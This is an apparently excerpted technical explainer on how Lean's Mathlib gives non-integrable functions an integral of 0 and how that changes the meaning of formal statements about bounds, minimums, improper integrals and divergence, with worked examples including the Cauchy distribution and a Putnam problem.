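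The lemma `norm_integral_le_of_norm_le` states that the norm of ∫ f is at most ∫ g if g is integrable and the norm of f is at most g almost everywhere. The function f need not be integrable or even measurable. Without the integrability of g, the lemma would fail for f = 1 and g = 1/x on (0,1), because ∫ g is 0 by default and the bound would become 1 ≤ 0.

For real functions, `integral_mono_of_nonneg` weakens the order law similarly. If 0 ≤ f ≤ g almost everywhere and g is integrable, then ∫ f ≤ ∫ g. This holds even if f is not integrable, because ∫ f is then 0 and ∫ g is at least 0. The lower bound on f excludes the example with −1/x and −1.

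If the norm of f is at most a constant C, then the norm of its integral is at most C times the measure of the domain. Mathlib assumes that the domain has finite measure. Without this assumption the bound would fail, because an infinite measure becomes 0 when converted to a real number. For example, the indicator of (0,1) on the real line is at most 1 and has integral 1, so the bound would be 1 ≤ 0.

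If the lintegral of a nonnegative function is at most a real number b, then the function's Bochner integral is also at most b, with no integrability hypothesis. The converse requires a proof that the function is integrable. For example, the Bochner integral of 1/x on (0,1) is 0, but the lintegral is ∞.

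## When does a missing integrability hypothesis change what a statement says?

On paper, "the integral of f is at most 5" means that f is integrable and its integral is at most 5. In Lean, the inequality also holds for every non-integrable function, because Mathlib defines the integral of such a function to be 0, which is at most 5. The equation "the integral of f is 7" means the same thing in both, because in Lean it can hold only if f is integrable.

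Replacing the integral with 0 shows whether omitting an integrability hypothesis changes a condition on a single integral. If the resulting statement is false, only integrable functions can satisfy the condition, so the hypothesis would be redundant. If it is true, every non-integrable function also satisfies the condition, so the condition is weaker in Lean than on paper.

A weaker condition in the conclusion makes a theorem easier to prove, but the theorem then establishes less. A weaker condition in a hypothesis makes the theorem stronger than intended because it applies to more functions, and the theorem is false if its conclusion fails for any of the additional functions.

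| Where the integral stands | Example | Effect of the missing hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| anywhere, in a condition that is false for 0 | the integral of f is 1 | same meaning |
| conclusion that is true for 0 | the integral of f is 0, or at most 5 | easier |
| hypothesis that is true for 0 | if the integral of u² is at most 5, then … | stronger, possibly false |
| existence claim with such a condition | some u solves the equation, and the integral of u² is at most 5 | easier |
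| non-existence claim with such a condition | no such u exists | stronger, possibly false |
| minimum of nonnegative integrals | the least integral of g² is 1 | false if g² can be non-integrable |
| anywhere, for a continuous function on a closed bounded interval | the integral of sin x from 0 to 1 is at most 5 | same meaning |

### Values other than zero

As noted above, the lemma `Integrable.of_integral_ne_zero` guarantees that a function with a nonzero integral is integrable. Mathlib has a separate version for the value 1:

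```lean
theorem integrable_of_integral_eq_one (h : ∫ x, f x ∂μ = 1) :
    Integrable f μ
```

The value 1 is common because every probability density has integral 1. For example, the Cauchy distribution with center x₀ and scale γ > 0 has the density

p(x) = γ / (π((x − x₀)² + γ²)).

Mathlib's *Cauchy Distribution over ℝ* includes the theorem that the Cauchy density p with scale γ has integral 1 over the real line. The theorem does not mention integrability, but a reader can deduce it, because Mathlib assigns integral 0 to any non-integrable function. The only hypothesis, γ ≠ 0, is not needed for integrability. When γ = 0, Mathlib's formula for p gives the zero function, which is integrable and has integral 0.

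An inequality about an integral also implies integrability if it is false for 0, as "greater than 0", "at least 2" and "at most −1" are. If someone states such an inequality for a function whose integral diverges, the statement is false in Lean, so the mistake tends to come to light when a proof attempt fails.

A general theorem that concludes that an integral is positive needs a hypothesis from which integrability follows. On paper, a positive function has a positive integral, even if that integral is infinite. In Lean, eˣ is positive everywhere, but its integral over the real line is 0. Mathlib's lemma `integral_exp_pos`, which states that the integral of exp(f(x)) is positive, therefore assumes that exp(f(x)) is integrable.

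If a single integral has a nonzero value, its integrand is integrable. The equation ∫ f + ∫ g = 1 implies only that at least one of f and g is integrable. On (0,1), for example, it holds for f(x) = 1/x and g(x) = 1, because 1/x is not integrable there and its integral is therefore 0 in Mathlib. If the right side of a formula for an integral contains variables, it may be 0 for some of their values, and for those values the formula does not imply integrability.

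### Conclusions that divergence can prove

The mean of a random variable with density p is the integral of x · p(x). For the Cauchy distribution this integral does not exist, and according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Cauchy distribution*, neither does any other moment of positive order. In Lean, however, the following theorem is provable for the distribution with center 0 and scale 1:

```lean
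theorem cauchy_mean :
    (∫ x, x * cauchyPDFReal 0 1 x) = 0
```

For x ≥ 1, x · p(x) is at least 1/(2πx). Mathlib has a theorem that 1/x is not integrable on [a, ∞) for any a, so x · p(x) is not integrable either, and its integral is 0 by `integral_undef`.

The result looks plausible because the density is symmetric about 0, and it can be proved without using the fact that the integral diverges. Replacing x by −x does not change the integral, but it changes the sign of x · p(x), so the integral equals its own negative and is therefore 0. Both steps hold in Lean for every function, as explained above, so every odd function on the real line has integral 0 in Lean. In ordinary mathematics, the argument requires the function to be integrable.

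The limit depends on how the integral is cut off. The integral of x · p(x) from −R to R is 0 for every R, but the integral from −R to 2R tends to (log 2)/π, or about 0.22, as R grows. Cook notes in *The truncated Cauchy paradox* that a suitable choice of endpoints gives any value.

If the density is symmetric about 5 instead of 0, someone relying on symmetry would expect the mean to be 5. But x · p(x) is still not integrable, so its integral in Lean still has the default value 0. The claim that the mean equals the center x₀ is therefore true in Lean only for x₀ = 0.

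The same happens with 1/x between −1 and 1. It is not integrable there by Mathlib's criterion, so its integral in Lean is 0. If we remove the interval from −ε to ε, the two remaining areas cancel, which again suggests 0. If we instead remove the interval from −ε to 2ε, the integral over the rest is −log 2 for every small ε.

In both examples, the integral has no value at all on paper, so "equals 0" is at least a defensible guess. But an upper bound can be false on paper and still provable in Lean. The second moment of the Cauchy distribution is the integral of x² · p(x), which tends to 1/π far from the center, so the integral is infinite. Cook illustrates the growth by comparing the variances of the distribution cut off at ±100 and at ±1000, which differ by a factor of 10. In Lean the second moment is 0, so "the second moment is at most C" is a theorem for C = 1 and for every other nonnegative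 C.

Mathlib itself contains conclusions of this type, such as the theorem described above that the integral of (z − w)ⁿ around a circle is 0 for every integer n other than −1. Mathlib's *Integral over a circle in ℂ* has a separate lemma, `integral_sub_zpow_of_undef`, that gives the default value 0 when w is on the circle and n is negative.

The separate lemma also covers n = −1. In that case the integral is 2πi for w inside the circle and 0 for w on it. The general theorem alone does not distinguish a computed zero from the default value. A user can check which it is with `circleIntegrable_sub_zpow_iff`, which lists the cases where the function is integrable.

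### Bounds in a hypothesis

Consider the equation u″ = u on the real line. Its solutions are the functions u(x) = a · eˣ + b · e⁻ˣ, and every solution except u = 0 grows exponentially in at least one direction. Physicists often exclude such solutions by requiring finite energy, which here could be a bound on the integral of u². On paper, the only solution that satisfies such a bound is u = 0. A direct translation into Lean is:

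```lean
theorem eq_zero_of_energy (u v : ℝ → ℝ) (C : ℝ)
    (hu : ∀ x, HasDerivAt u (v x) x)
    (hv : ∀ x, HasDerivAt v (u x) x)
    (hE : (∫ x, u x ^ 2) ≤ C) :
    ∀ x, u x = 0
```

The first two hypotheses state that u′ = v and v′ = u, and `hE` is the energy bound. This theorem is false. If u(x) = eˣ, then u² = e²ˣ is not integrable, so its integral is 0 in Lean, and `hE` holds for C = 1. Every solution of the equation satisfies `hE` for every C ≥ 0.

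In other problems, a bound like `hE` excludes functions whose energy is finite but too large, yet admits those with infinite energy, which it most needs to exclude. For example, suppose the bound on the energy over (0,1) is 1. The constant function 2 has energy 4, so the bound excludes it. The function 1/√x has infinite energy, but it satisfies the bound in Lean, where the integral defining its energy is 0. The Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids also has a bounded-energy condition.

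A theorem with a weakened hypothesis can still be true. Suppose we add the conditions u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 0 to the theorem above. The first condition leaves only multiples of eˣ − e⁻ˣ, and the second then forces u = 0, whether or not the energy is finite. The formal theorem is stronger than its author intended, because it also covers solutions with infinite energy. Its proof therefore also proves the intended theorem, which is a special case.

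**Existence and uniqueness.** On paper, u = 0 is the only solution of u″ = u that satisfies ∫ u² ≤ 1. In Lean, every solution satisfies this bound, because ∫ u² is 0 when u² is not integrable. The claim that some nonzero solution satisfies the bound is therefore false on paper but true in Lean, with eˣ as an example. The claims that no nonzero solution satisfies the bound and that exactly one solution does are true on paper but false in Lean.

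These claims all use the condition ∫ u² ≤ 1. If we replace it with ∫ u² = 1, the normalization condition for a wave function in quantum mechanics, they all mean the same in Lean as on paper. No solution satisfies the new condition on paper, and none does in Lean, where ∫ u² is 0 for every solution, including eˣ.

### Minimums

Suppose we want to minimize the integral of g² over functions g on (0,1) with g(x) ≥ 1 for every x. On paper, the minimum is 1, because g² is at least 1 everywhere and the constant function g = 1 attains this value. In Lean, the minimum is 0, because g(x) = 1/x also satisfies the constraint and the integral of g² = 1/x², which is not integrable on (0,1), is defined to be 0.

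The integral of g² is never negative, so the minimum in Lean is 0, attained by exactly those admissible g for which g² is not integrable. A formal statement that the minimum is 1 is therefore false, and it is easy to prove that the minimum is 0. If the constraint is g ≥ 10 instead, the true minimum is 100, but g(x) = 10/x again gives an integral of 0 in Lean.

For nonnegative functions, a maximum of integrals can be wrong in a different way, because Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite integral. For example, every function c/x with c ≥ 1 has an infinite integral over (0,1), but in Lean all these integrals are 0, so their maximum is 0.

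Lean's notation for an infimum, or greatest lower bound, can introduce a second default into a minimization problem. A formula such as

```lean
⨅ (g : ℝ → ℝ) (_ : ∀ x, 1 ≤ g x), ∫ x in (0:ℝ)..1, g x ^ 2
```

contains an inner infimum over proofs that g satisfies the constraint. If g violates it, there are no such proofs, and Mathlib sets the infimum of the empty set of real numbers to 0. The whole expression is then 0 because of functions that were never admissible, and this would happen even if every integral in it had its ordinary value. In [0, ∞] the infimum of the empty set is ∞, so inadmissible functions have no effect there.

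Meiburg and colleagues had to decide how to handle infinite values under a minimum when they formalized the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. The lemma concerns tests that distinguish one quantum state from a set of alternatives, and it equates the rate at which the probability of error shrinks with a limit of minimums of relative entropies. Relative entropy measures how easily one can tell two states apart, and it is ∞ for some pairs. Its definition uses a trace instead of an integral, but the choice of a default value raises the same problem.

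Meiburg and colleagues write that a definition in Mathlib's usual style would give 0 in the infinite case and would have let them work with real numbers throughout. They chose values in [0, ∞] instead because the lemma's statement depends on the definition.

For example, suppose one coin always lands heads, and the alternatives land heads with probability t, where 0 ≤ t ≤ ½. The relative entropy is −log t, which is smallest for the fair coin, t = ½, where it equals log 2. This matches the error rate, since a fair coin lands heads n times in a row with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For t = 0 the relative entropy is ∞, because that coin always lands tails and a single toss distinguishes it from the first. If the relative entropy defaulted to 0 there, the coin that is easiest to identify would give the minimum, and the lemma would give an error rate of 0 instead of log 2.

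The choice made the proofs harder, because one cannot cancel infinite terms. It also exposed a gap in the published proof by Hayashi and Yamasaki, which subtracts two relative entropies as if both were finite. Meiburg and colleagues repaired the step by using only sums. They write that they could not have caught the error with the other definition.

### A formula where the defaults sometimes cancel

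If a formula contains several operations with default values, an incorrect version of it can pass some tests by coincidence. Mathlib's *Integration of specific interval integrals* gives the integral of 1/x as

```lean
theorem integral_one_div (h : 0 ∉ Set.uIcc a b) :
    ∫ x in a..b, 1 / x = Real.log (b / a)
```

Here `Set.uIcc a b` is the closed interval between a and b, whichever is larger. Without `h`, the left side is 0 whenever zero lies in the interval. The right side still has a value for all a and b, because division and the logarithm are total functions. According to Mathlib's *Real logarithm*, the logarithm of a negative number is the logarithm of its absolute value, and log 0 = 0. Mathlib uses this extension because it makes log(xy) = log x + log y true for all nonzero x and y, and makes 1/x the derivative of the logarithm everywhere except at 0.

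| a | b | Integral of 1/x from a to b | log(b/a) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | log 2 | log 2 | true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | log(1/0) = log 0 = 0 | true |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | log(−1) = log 1 = 0 | true |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | log(−2) = log 2 | false |

For the interval from 0 to 1, the equation depends on three defaults: the integral of a non-integrable function, division by zero and the logarithm of zero. From −1 to 1, it depends on the integral's default and on the extension of the logarithm to negative numbers. From −1 to 2, the equation fails because the left side is 0 and the right side is log 2. Removing the interval from −ε to ε and letting ε tend to 0 on paper also gives log 2.

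Without `h`, the equation fails exactly when a and b have opposite signs and different absolute values. In all other cases, either zero lies outside the interval and the formula is correct, or both sides are 0. The formula holds in the two most obvious problem cases, (0,1) and (−1,1), so someone who tested only those might conclude that `h` is unnecessary. But without `h` the formula is not true for all a and b, so Lean would not accept a proof of the general theorem. A statement about only the interval from 0 to 1 would be provable and would look like an evaluation of a divergent integral.

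The corresponding formula for x⁻² fails even when zero is only an endpoint of the interval. Mathlib's lemma for integer powers, `integral_zpow`, gives the integral of xⁿ from a to b as (bⁿ⁺¹ − aⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1). For negative n, it assumes that n is not −1 and that zero lies outside the interval. With n = −2 on the interval from 0 to 1, the right side is (1 − 0⁻¹)/(−1), which is −1 in Lean because 0⁻¹ = 0. The integral is 0 by default because x⁻² is not integrable on this interval, so the two sides differ.

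A condition that zero is not in the interval is not always necessary, though. An older version of the same Mathlib page also includes it in the theorem that the integral of log x from a to b is b · log b − a · log a − b + a. The logarithm tends to −∞ at zero slowly enough to be integrable, and the formula holds for all a and b. For example, both sides are −1 when a = 0 and b = 1.

### When no hypothesis is necessary

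A continuous function on a closed bounded interval is bounded and measurable, so it is integrable. A statement about its integral therefore means the same in Lean as on paper, wherever the integral appears in the statement. For this reason, Mathlib's formulas for the integrals from a to b of sin x, eˣ, 1/(1 + x²) and xⁿ, where n is a natural number, have no hypotheses.

Each part of the condition is needed. The function 1/x is continuous on the open interval (0,1) but not on [0,1], even though Lean defines it at x = 0 by assigning it the value 0. The constant function 1 is continuous everywhere, but its integral over the real line diverges because the line is unbounded. The solution eˣ in the energy example is also continuous, so adding a continuity hypothesis to that theorem would not have made it true.

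If u is continuous on [0,1], however, then u² is integrable, and "the integral of u² from 0 to 1 is at most C" keeps its usual meaning even as a hypothesis. A weaker condition is enough, since any bounded measurable function on a domain of finite measure is integrable. This includes every monotone function on a closed bounded interval.

Each level of a nested integral needs its own integrability check. In *How to prove a multiple integral is Integrable?*, Liu (2024) asked the Lean forum how to prove that the double integral of 1/(1 − xyz) over y and z is integrable as a function of x, where all three variables run from 0 to 1. Eric Wieser called the statement risky because if the inner integral diverged, Mathlib would set it to zero and the outer function would be integrable anyway.

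Kudryashov replied that the inner integral is well defined for 0 ≤ x < 1, since 1/(1 − xyz) is then continuous in y and z on the closed unit square. Wieser agreed that the statement was presumably true, but called it "much weaker than the one that was intended". Liu argued informally that the triple integral is finite, but the formal statement does not express that.

The same statement is provable in Lean for 1/(xyz), although the triple integral is infinite. For every x between 0 and 1, the inner double integral diverges, so its value in Lean is 0. The outer function is therefore constantly 0 and provably integrable. A nonzero result doesn't rule out a default value at an inner level either. In Degenne's example above, one iterated integral is 1 although its inner integral diverges for every x outside [0,1].

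Liu wanted to prove that the triple integral is positive. The question came up because the lemma for proving an integral positive assumes integrability. For a nonnegative measurable function, positivity at every level would be enough to show that the triple integral is finite. If the integral over z is positive for all x and y, the integral over y is positive for all x, and the integral over x is positive, then none of these values is the default zero, so each integral is finite in the ordinary sense. By Tonelli's theorem, the version of Fubini's theorem for nonnegative functions, the integral over the cube is then finite too.

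## How should improper and divergent integrals be stated?

Tables of integrals give π/2 for the integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to ∞. The direct translation into Lean is false:

```lean
(∫ x in Set.Ioi (0:ℝ), Real.sin x / x) = Real.pi / 2
```

Here `Set.Ioi 0` is the interval (0, ∞). The function is not integrable there, so the left side is 0, and a user can prove the negation of the equation. The improper integral, which is a limit, equals π/2.

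The function sin(x)/x is not integrable on (0, ∞) because the integral of |sin(x)/x| diverges. Between kπ and (k + 1)π, x is at most (k + 1)π and the area under |sin x| is 2, so the integral of |sin(x)/x| over this interval is at least 2/((k + 1)π). Adding these bounds for k = 0, 1, 2, … gives 2/π times the harmonic series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which diverges, although the bound for the first million intervals is only about 9.2. Without the absolute value, the contributions from successive intervals alternate in sign and shrink toward zero, so the integral from 0 to R converges as R grows. It is about 1.85, 1.42, 1.67 and 1.49 for R = π, 2π, 3π and 4π, and its limit is π/2, or about 1.57.

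The correct formal statement is a limit of interval integrals:

```lean
theorem improper_sin_div :
    Tendsto (fun R : ℝ => ∫ x in (0:ℝ)..R, Real.sin x / x)
      atTop (𝓝 (Real.pi / 2))
```

In words, the integral from 0 to R tends to π/2 as R → ∞. `Tendsto` is Mathlib's general notion of a limit, `atTop` stands for R → ∞, and `𝓝 c` stands for convergence to c. Each integral inside the limit has its ordinary value, because sin(x)/x is measurable and stays between −1 and 1. At x = 0 Lean computes 0/0 = 0, but the value at a single point does not affect the integral.

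The forum thread *Integrals on [0, +inf[ as limits* (van Doorn, Brasca and Buzzard, 2021) explains why Lebesgue's integral excludes functions like sin(x)/x. Buzzard replaced sin(x)/x with a step function that equals (−1)ⁿ/n between n − 1 and n. Its integral from 0 to N is −1 + ½ − ⅓ + … ± 1/N, which tends to −log 2. Brasca pointed out that rearranging the terms can make this series sum to 37. But rearranging the terms only moves the steps along the line, which should not change an integral that depends only on the sizes of sets.

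### Convergence and principal values

An author who writes "the integral is c" on paper may mean any of several things, and each has its own form in Lean:

| Claim | Lean |
|---|---|
| f is integrable on (a, ∞) with integral c | `IntegrableOn f (Set.Ioi a) ∧ (∫ x in Set.Ioi a, f x) = c` |
| the improper integral from a to ∞ is c | `Tendsto (fun R => ∫ x in a..R, f x) atTop (𝓝 c)` |
| the improper integral from a to ∞ converges | `∃ c, Tendsto (fun R => ∫ x in a..R, f x) atTop (𝓝 c)` |
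| the principal value over the real line is c | `Tendsto (fun R => ∫ x in (-R)..R, f x) atTop (𝓝 c)` |
| the principal value from a to b, with a singularity at 0, is c | `Tendsto (fun ε => (∫ x in a..(-ε), f x) + ∫ x in ε..b, f x) (𝓝[>] 0) (𝓝 c)` |

Integrability with value c implies that the improper integral is c, but sin(x)/x shows that the converse fails.

Even inside a limit, interval integrals can take the default value 0. The pen-and-paper definition, as in the lecture notes *The Riemann Integral*, also requires f to be integrable on every shortened interval, but the `Tendsto` statements in the table express only the existence of the limit. For 1/x with a = 0, Mathlib's integral from 0 to R is 0 for every R > 0, so the third statement in the table is provable with c = 0. This integral is improper at both 0 and ∞, and the limit handles only ∞. An author can split the integral at 1 and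 state a limit for each end. If the integral is meant to be improper only at ∞, it is enough to add the condition `∀ R > a, IntervalIntegrable f volume a R`.

When c is not 0, the limit already implies this condition, because the integrals from a to R must be nonzero for all large R. f is therefore integrable from a to R for those R, and so on every shorter interval. This is why the theorem about sin(x)/x does not need the condition added.

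A Cauchy principal value is a limit taken with symmetric cutoffs. Its existence is a weaker condition than convergence of the ordinary improper integral, which over the real line requires a separate limit for each half. For example, f(x) = x has principal value 0 over the real line, although neither half of the integral converges.

For the Cauchy distribution centered at 5, the integral for the mean has the default value 0 in Lean. Its principal value, which is the limit of the integral from −R to R as R tends to infinity, is 5. To see this, write x as (x − 5) + 5. The integral of the first term against the density tends to 0, and the integral of the second tends to 5 times the total probability, which is 1. A theorem that gives the center as the answer is therefore true if it is stated with this symmetric limit.

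The notation `𝓝[>] 0` means that ε approaches 0 from above. For 1/x from −1 to 2, the sum of the integrals over [−1, −ε] and [ε, 2] then tends to log 2. Replacing `𝓝[>] 0` by `𝓝[≠] 0` would also admit negative ε, for which both intervals contain 0 and both integrals default to 0. The claim that the limit is log 2 would then be false.

### Four ways to say that an integral diverges

"The integral of f from a to ∞ diverges" also has several translations:

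- f is not integrable: `¬ IntegrableOn f (Set.Ioi a)`.
- The lintegral is infinite: `(∫⁻ x in Set.Ioi a, ENNReal.ofReal (f x)) = ⊤`, where `⊤` is Lean's notation for ∞.
- The integrals tend to infinity: `Tendsto (fun R => ∫ x in a..R, f x) atTop atTop`.
- The integrals have no finite limit: `¬ ∃ c, Tendsto (fun R => ∫ x in a..R, f x) atTop (𝓝 c)`.

These statements are not equivalent. The table shows which of them are true in Lean for six functions, where V is the non-measurable Vitali set from above:

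| Function | Not integrable | Lintegral is ∞ | Integrals tend to ∞ | No finite limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x on (1, ∞) | true | true | true | true |
| −1/x on (1, ∞) | true | false | false | true |
| sin x on (0, ∞) | true | true | false | true |
| sin(x)/x on (0, ∞) | true | true | false | false |
| 1/x on (0, ∞) | true | true | false | false |
| indicator of V on (0, ∞) | true | false | false | false |

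For −1/x, `ENNReal.ofReal` replaces every value with 0, so the lintegral is 0. The integral of sin x from 0 to R is 1 − cos R, which oscillates between 0 and 2 as R grows. In the last two rows, the limit exists only because the integral from 0 to R defaults to 0 for every R ≥ 1.

"The integrals tend to ∞" is the strongest of the four and implies the others. "Not integrable" is the weakest and can hold even when the improper integral converges. An author who wants to say that the integral of an oscillating function diverges should therefore use the fourth form instead, together with integrability on bounded intervals.

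For a nonnegative function that is integrable on every bounded interval, all four statements are equivalent. Its integrals from a to R increase with R, so if they stay bounded, the function is integrable, and otherwise they tend to ∞. The weakest statement, that the function is not integrable, therefore implies the other three. Carleson, a Lean project about the convergence of Fourier series, uses this form for powers. Its theorem `not_integrableOn_Ioi_rpow'` states that xˢ is not integrable on (a, ∞) if a ≥ 0 and s ≥ −1.

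### Mathlib's theorems for unbounded intervals

Mathlib treats (a, ∞) like any other set and does not define the integral over it as a limit. Limits are still the practical way to compute such integrals, so Mathlib has a file of theorems that connect the two. These theorems use an `AECover`, which is a family of measurable sets φᵢ such that almost every point eventually belongs to φᵢ. For example, the intervals (0, n] form an `AECover` of (0, ∞).

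Three general theorems cover the main cases:

1. If f is measurable with values in [0, ∞], its lintegrals over φᵢ tend to its lintegral over the whole space.
2. If f is integrable, its integrals over φᵢ tend to its integral over the whole space.
3. If f is integrable on each φᵢ and the integrals of its norm over φᵢ converge to a real number, then f is integrable.

The sets φᵢ need not be intervals or increase with i, which shows why the second theorem has to assume integrability. For sin(x)/x, let φₙ consist of (0, 2nπ] and all the positive arches between 2nπ and 4nπ. Every point of (0, ∞) eventually belongs to φₙ. The extra arches contribute about 1/(jπ) each, for j from n to 2n − 1, and add up to nearly (log 2)/π. The integrals over φₙ tend to about 1.79 instead of 1.57. If a function is integrable, its integrals have the same limit for every such family.

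Mathlib also states versions for half-lines, which differ in what they assume:

| Theorem | Conclusion | Integrability |
|---|---|---|
| `intervalIntegral_tendsto_integral_Ioi` | integrals from a to bᵢ tend to the integral over (a, ∞) if bᵢ → ∞ | assumed |
| `integral_Ioi_of_hasDerivAt_of_tendsto` | the integral of f′ over (a, ∞) is m − f(a), where m is the limit of f at ∞ | assumed for f′ |
| `integral_Ioi_of_hasDerivAt_of_nonneg` | the same formula, if f′ ≥ 0 | derived |
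| `integrableOn_Ioi_of_intervalIntegral_norm_bounded` | f is integrable on (a, ∞) | derived from a bound on the integrals of the norm |
| `integral_comp_rpow_Ioi` | substituting y = xᵖ preserves the integral over (0, ∞), for p ≠ 0 | not needed |
| `tendsto_integral_Ioi_zero` | the integral over (bᵢ, ∞) tends to 0 if bᵢ → ∞ | not needed |

The second row is the fundamental theorem of calculus on a half-line. Let f(R) be the integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to R. Then f is continuous at 0, has derivative sin(x)/x for x > 0, and tends to π/2, so it satisfies every hypothesis except the integrability of f′. Without that hypothesis, the theorem would give 0 = π/2.

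If f′ is nonnegative, its integrability follows from the limit m, because the integral of |f′| from a to R is f(R) − f(a), which can't exceed m − f(a). For example, arctan has the nonnegative derivative 1/(1 + x²) and tends to π/2, so the third theorem gives π/2 for the integral of 1/(1 + x²) over (0, ∞) without a separate proof of integrability. Mathlib has a matching theorem for f′ ≤ 0.

In the 2021 thread, Anatole Dedecker noticed that Brasca's counterexample should not apply to nonnegative functions. Two days later he had proved two lemmas, one for integrable functions and one for nonnegative functions that are integrable on each set of the family. Mathlib now contains more general versions of both.

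The last theorem in the table is easy to misread because "the tail of the integral tends to 0" expresses convergence on paper. In Lean, the tail tends to 0 for every function, including the constant 1, whose integral over (b, ∞) is 0 by default for every b. A formal statement therefore cannot use vanishing tails as a test for convergence.

Other theorems derive integrability from the size of a function. According to Mathlib's *Integrals with exponential decay at ∞*, a function that is continuous on [a, ∞) and decays at least as fast as e⁻ᵇˣ for some b > 0 is integrable on (a, ∞). For particular functions, Mathlib's *Evaluation of specific improper integrals* often has one theorem for integrability and another for the value. For example, `integrableOn_exp_neg_Ioi` states that e⁻ˣ is integrable on (c, ∞), and `integral_exp_neg_Ioi` states that its integral there is e⁻ᶜ. The value already implies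 integrability, since e⁻ᶜ is never 0, but anyone who needs integrability to add this integral to another can cite the first theorem directly.

### The gauge integral

The gauge integral, also called the Henstock–Kurzweil integral, assigns values to some functions that are not Lebesgue integrable. Like the Riemann integral, it is defined using Riemann sums: we divide [a, b] into short intervals [u, v], pick a point t in each, and add up the products f(t) · (v − u). Riemann's definition requires all the intervals to be shorter than one fixed number. The gauge integral instead uses a function δ, called a gauge, that assigns a positive number δ(t) to each point t, and requires only that the interval containing t stay within distance δ(t) of t. *Henstock-Kurzweil Gauge Integral in the Non-Gaussian Regime* (Berdinsky, 2026) explains that this permits very small intervals where the function oscillates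 violently and larger ones where it is well behaved.

The gauge integral of f is y if, for every ε > 0, there is a gauge for which all permitted sums are within ε of y.

With this definition, every derivative is integrable. If f is differentiable at t, then there is a distance δ(t) > 0 such that f(v) − f(u) differs from f′(t) · (v − u) by at most ε · (v − u) whenever u ≤ t ≤ v and both u and v are within δ(t) of t. With this choice of δ, the differences f(v) − f(u) over all the intervals add up to f(b) − f(a), and the total error is at most ε · (b − a). The derivative of x² sin(1/x²) from the earlier example therefore has gauge integral sin 1 from 0 to 1, although its Bochner integral in Mathlib is 0.

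Mathlib has this integral as one of its box integrals, where a box is a bounded product of intervals in ℝⁿ. The central notion is a relation:

```lean
BoxIntegral.HasIntegral I l f μ.toBoxAdditive.toSMul y
```

`HasIntegral` states that f has integral y on the box I with respect to μ. The parameter l selects the kind of integral, such as Riemann, Henstock or McShane. The McShane integral lets the sample point t lie outside its interval, and for real functions it agrees with the Lebesgue integral. Like Isabelle's `has_integral`, `HasIntegral` involves no default value. Mathlib also defines a box integral as a total function, which returns 0 for non-integrable functions.

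Mathlib's *McShane integrability vs Bochner integrability* proves that, if the target space is complete, a function that is Bochner integrable on a box is also McShane and Henstock integrable there, with the same integral. Bochner integrability therefore implies the corresponding `HasIntegral` statement, but the derivative above shows that the converse can fail.

The gauge integral gives a value to integrals that converge through cancellation, but not to those with infinite area. A nonnegative function has a gauge integral only if it is Lebesgue integrable, so 1/x on (0, 1) still has none. `HasIntegral` does not apply directly to sin(x)/x on (0, ∞) because boxes are bounded. The substitution x = t/(1 − t) turns the integrand into sin(t/(1 − t))/(t(1 − t)) on (0, 1). By Hake's theorem, the gauge integral of this new function equals the improper integral, π/2. For most purposes, the limit of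 interval integrals is simpler to write and read.

### A competition problem

The Putnam is an annual mathematics competition for undergraduates. Problem A4 of Putnam Competition's *The 61st William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2000) asks for a proof that the integral of sin(x) · sin(x²) from 0 to B converges as B → ∞. The official wording already contains the limit, and a faithful Lean version keeps it:

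```lean
theorem putnam_2000_a4 : ∃ c : ℝ,
    Tendsto (fun B : ℝ => ∫ x in (0:ℝ)..B, Real.sin x * Real.sin (x ^ 2))
      atTop (𝓝 c)
```

The function is continuous, so the integrals inside the limit have their ordinary values.

Two shorter translations would be wrong. "The integral exists" could become `∃ c, (∫ x in Set.Ioi 0, f x) = c`. This is trivially true for every f, because c can be the left side itself. It could also become `IntegrableOn f (Set.Ioi 0)`, which is false for the function in the problem. Since its values lie between −1 and 1, its absolute value is at least its square,

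sin²(x) · sin²(x²) = ¼ (1 − cos 2x)(1 − cos 2x²).

The integral of this square from 0 to B is B/4 plus terms that stay bounded, so it grows without limit.

The problem has a short solution in which no default value can appear. The function equals ½ cos(x² − x) − ½ cos(x² + x). Completing the squares gives x² − x = (x − ½)² − ¼ and x² + x = (x + ½)² − ¼. After a shift of the variable, both terms are integrals of h(u) = cos(u² − ¼), one from −½ to B − ½ and the other from ½ to B + ½. The common part cancels, which leaves

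½ (∫ from −½ to ½ of h) − ½ (∫ from B − ½ to B + ½ of h).

Integrating by parts once shows that the last integral is at most 1/(B − ½) in absolute value. The limit is therefore the integral of h from 0 to ½, or about 0.49. Every integrand here is continuous on a closed bounded interval, so proving integrability in Lean requires little beyond continuity.

A published solution is harder to transfer to Lean. Scholes (2001), in *61st Putnam 2000*, integrates by parts from 0 and separately treats the two resulting functions, cos(x²) cos(x)/(2x) and cos(x²) sin(x)/(2x²). Their difference is bounded near 0, but each behaves like 1/(2x) there, so neither is integrable from 0. He also bounds the second by an integral of 1/(2x²) from 0, which diverges. A human reader can repair this by starting at 1, because the integral from 0 to 1 is finite and doesn't affect convergence. Lean would accept the formulas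 for the separate integrals and give both the value 0, but the rule for splitting the integral of a difference would not apply, since it requires both functions to be integrable. Whoever formalizes the solution therefore has to make the repair explicitly.

### Integrability as a companion theorem

A definition that contains an integral usually cannot carry an integrability hypothesis, since Mathlib's style is to define functions for all inputs. An author can instead prove integrability as a separate theorem next to the definition. Berdinsky, in a single-author preprint about integrals from quantum field theory, does this for the integral over the real line of

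w(x) = exp(−(ω/2)x² + jx − λx⁴).

The Lean definition, `nonGaussianOneModeIntegral`, is simply Mathlib's integral of w and accepts any real ω, j and λ. The companion theorem states where the definition has its intended meaning:

```lean
theorem nonGaussianOneModeFinite (om j lam : ℝ)
    (hom : 0 < om) (hlam : 0 ≤ lam) :
    Integrable (oneModeWeight om j lam)
```

Here `om` and `lam` stand for ω and λ, and `oneModeWeight` is w. For λ ≥ 0, the term −λx⁴ can only make w smaller, so a Gaussian bounds w. For λ < 0, w grows without bound and the integral in Lean is 0.

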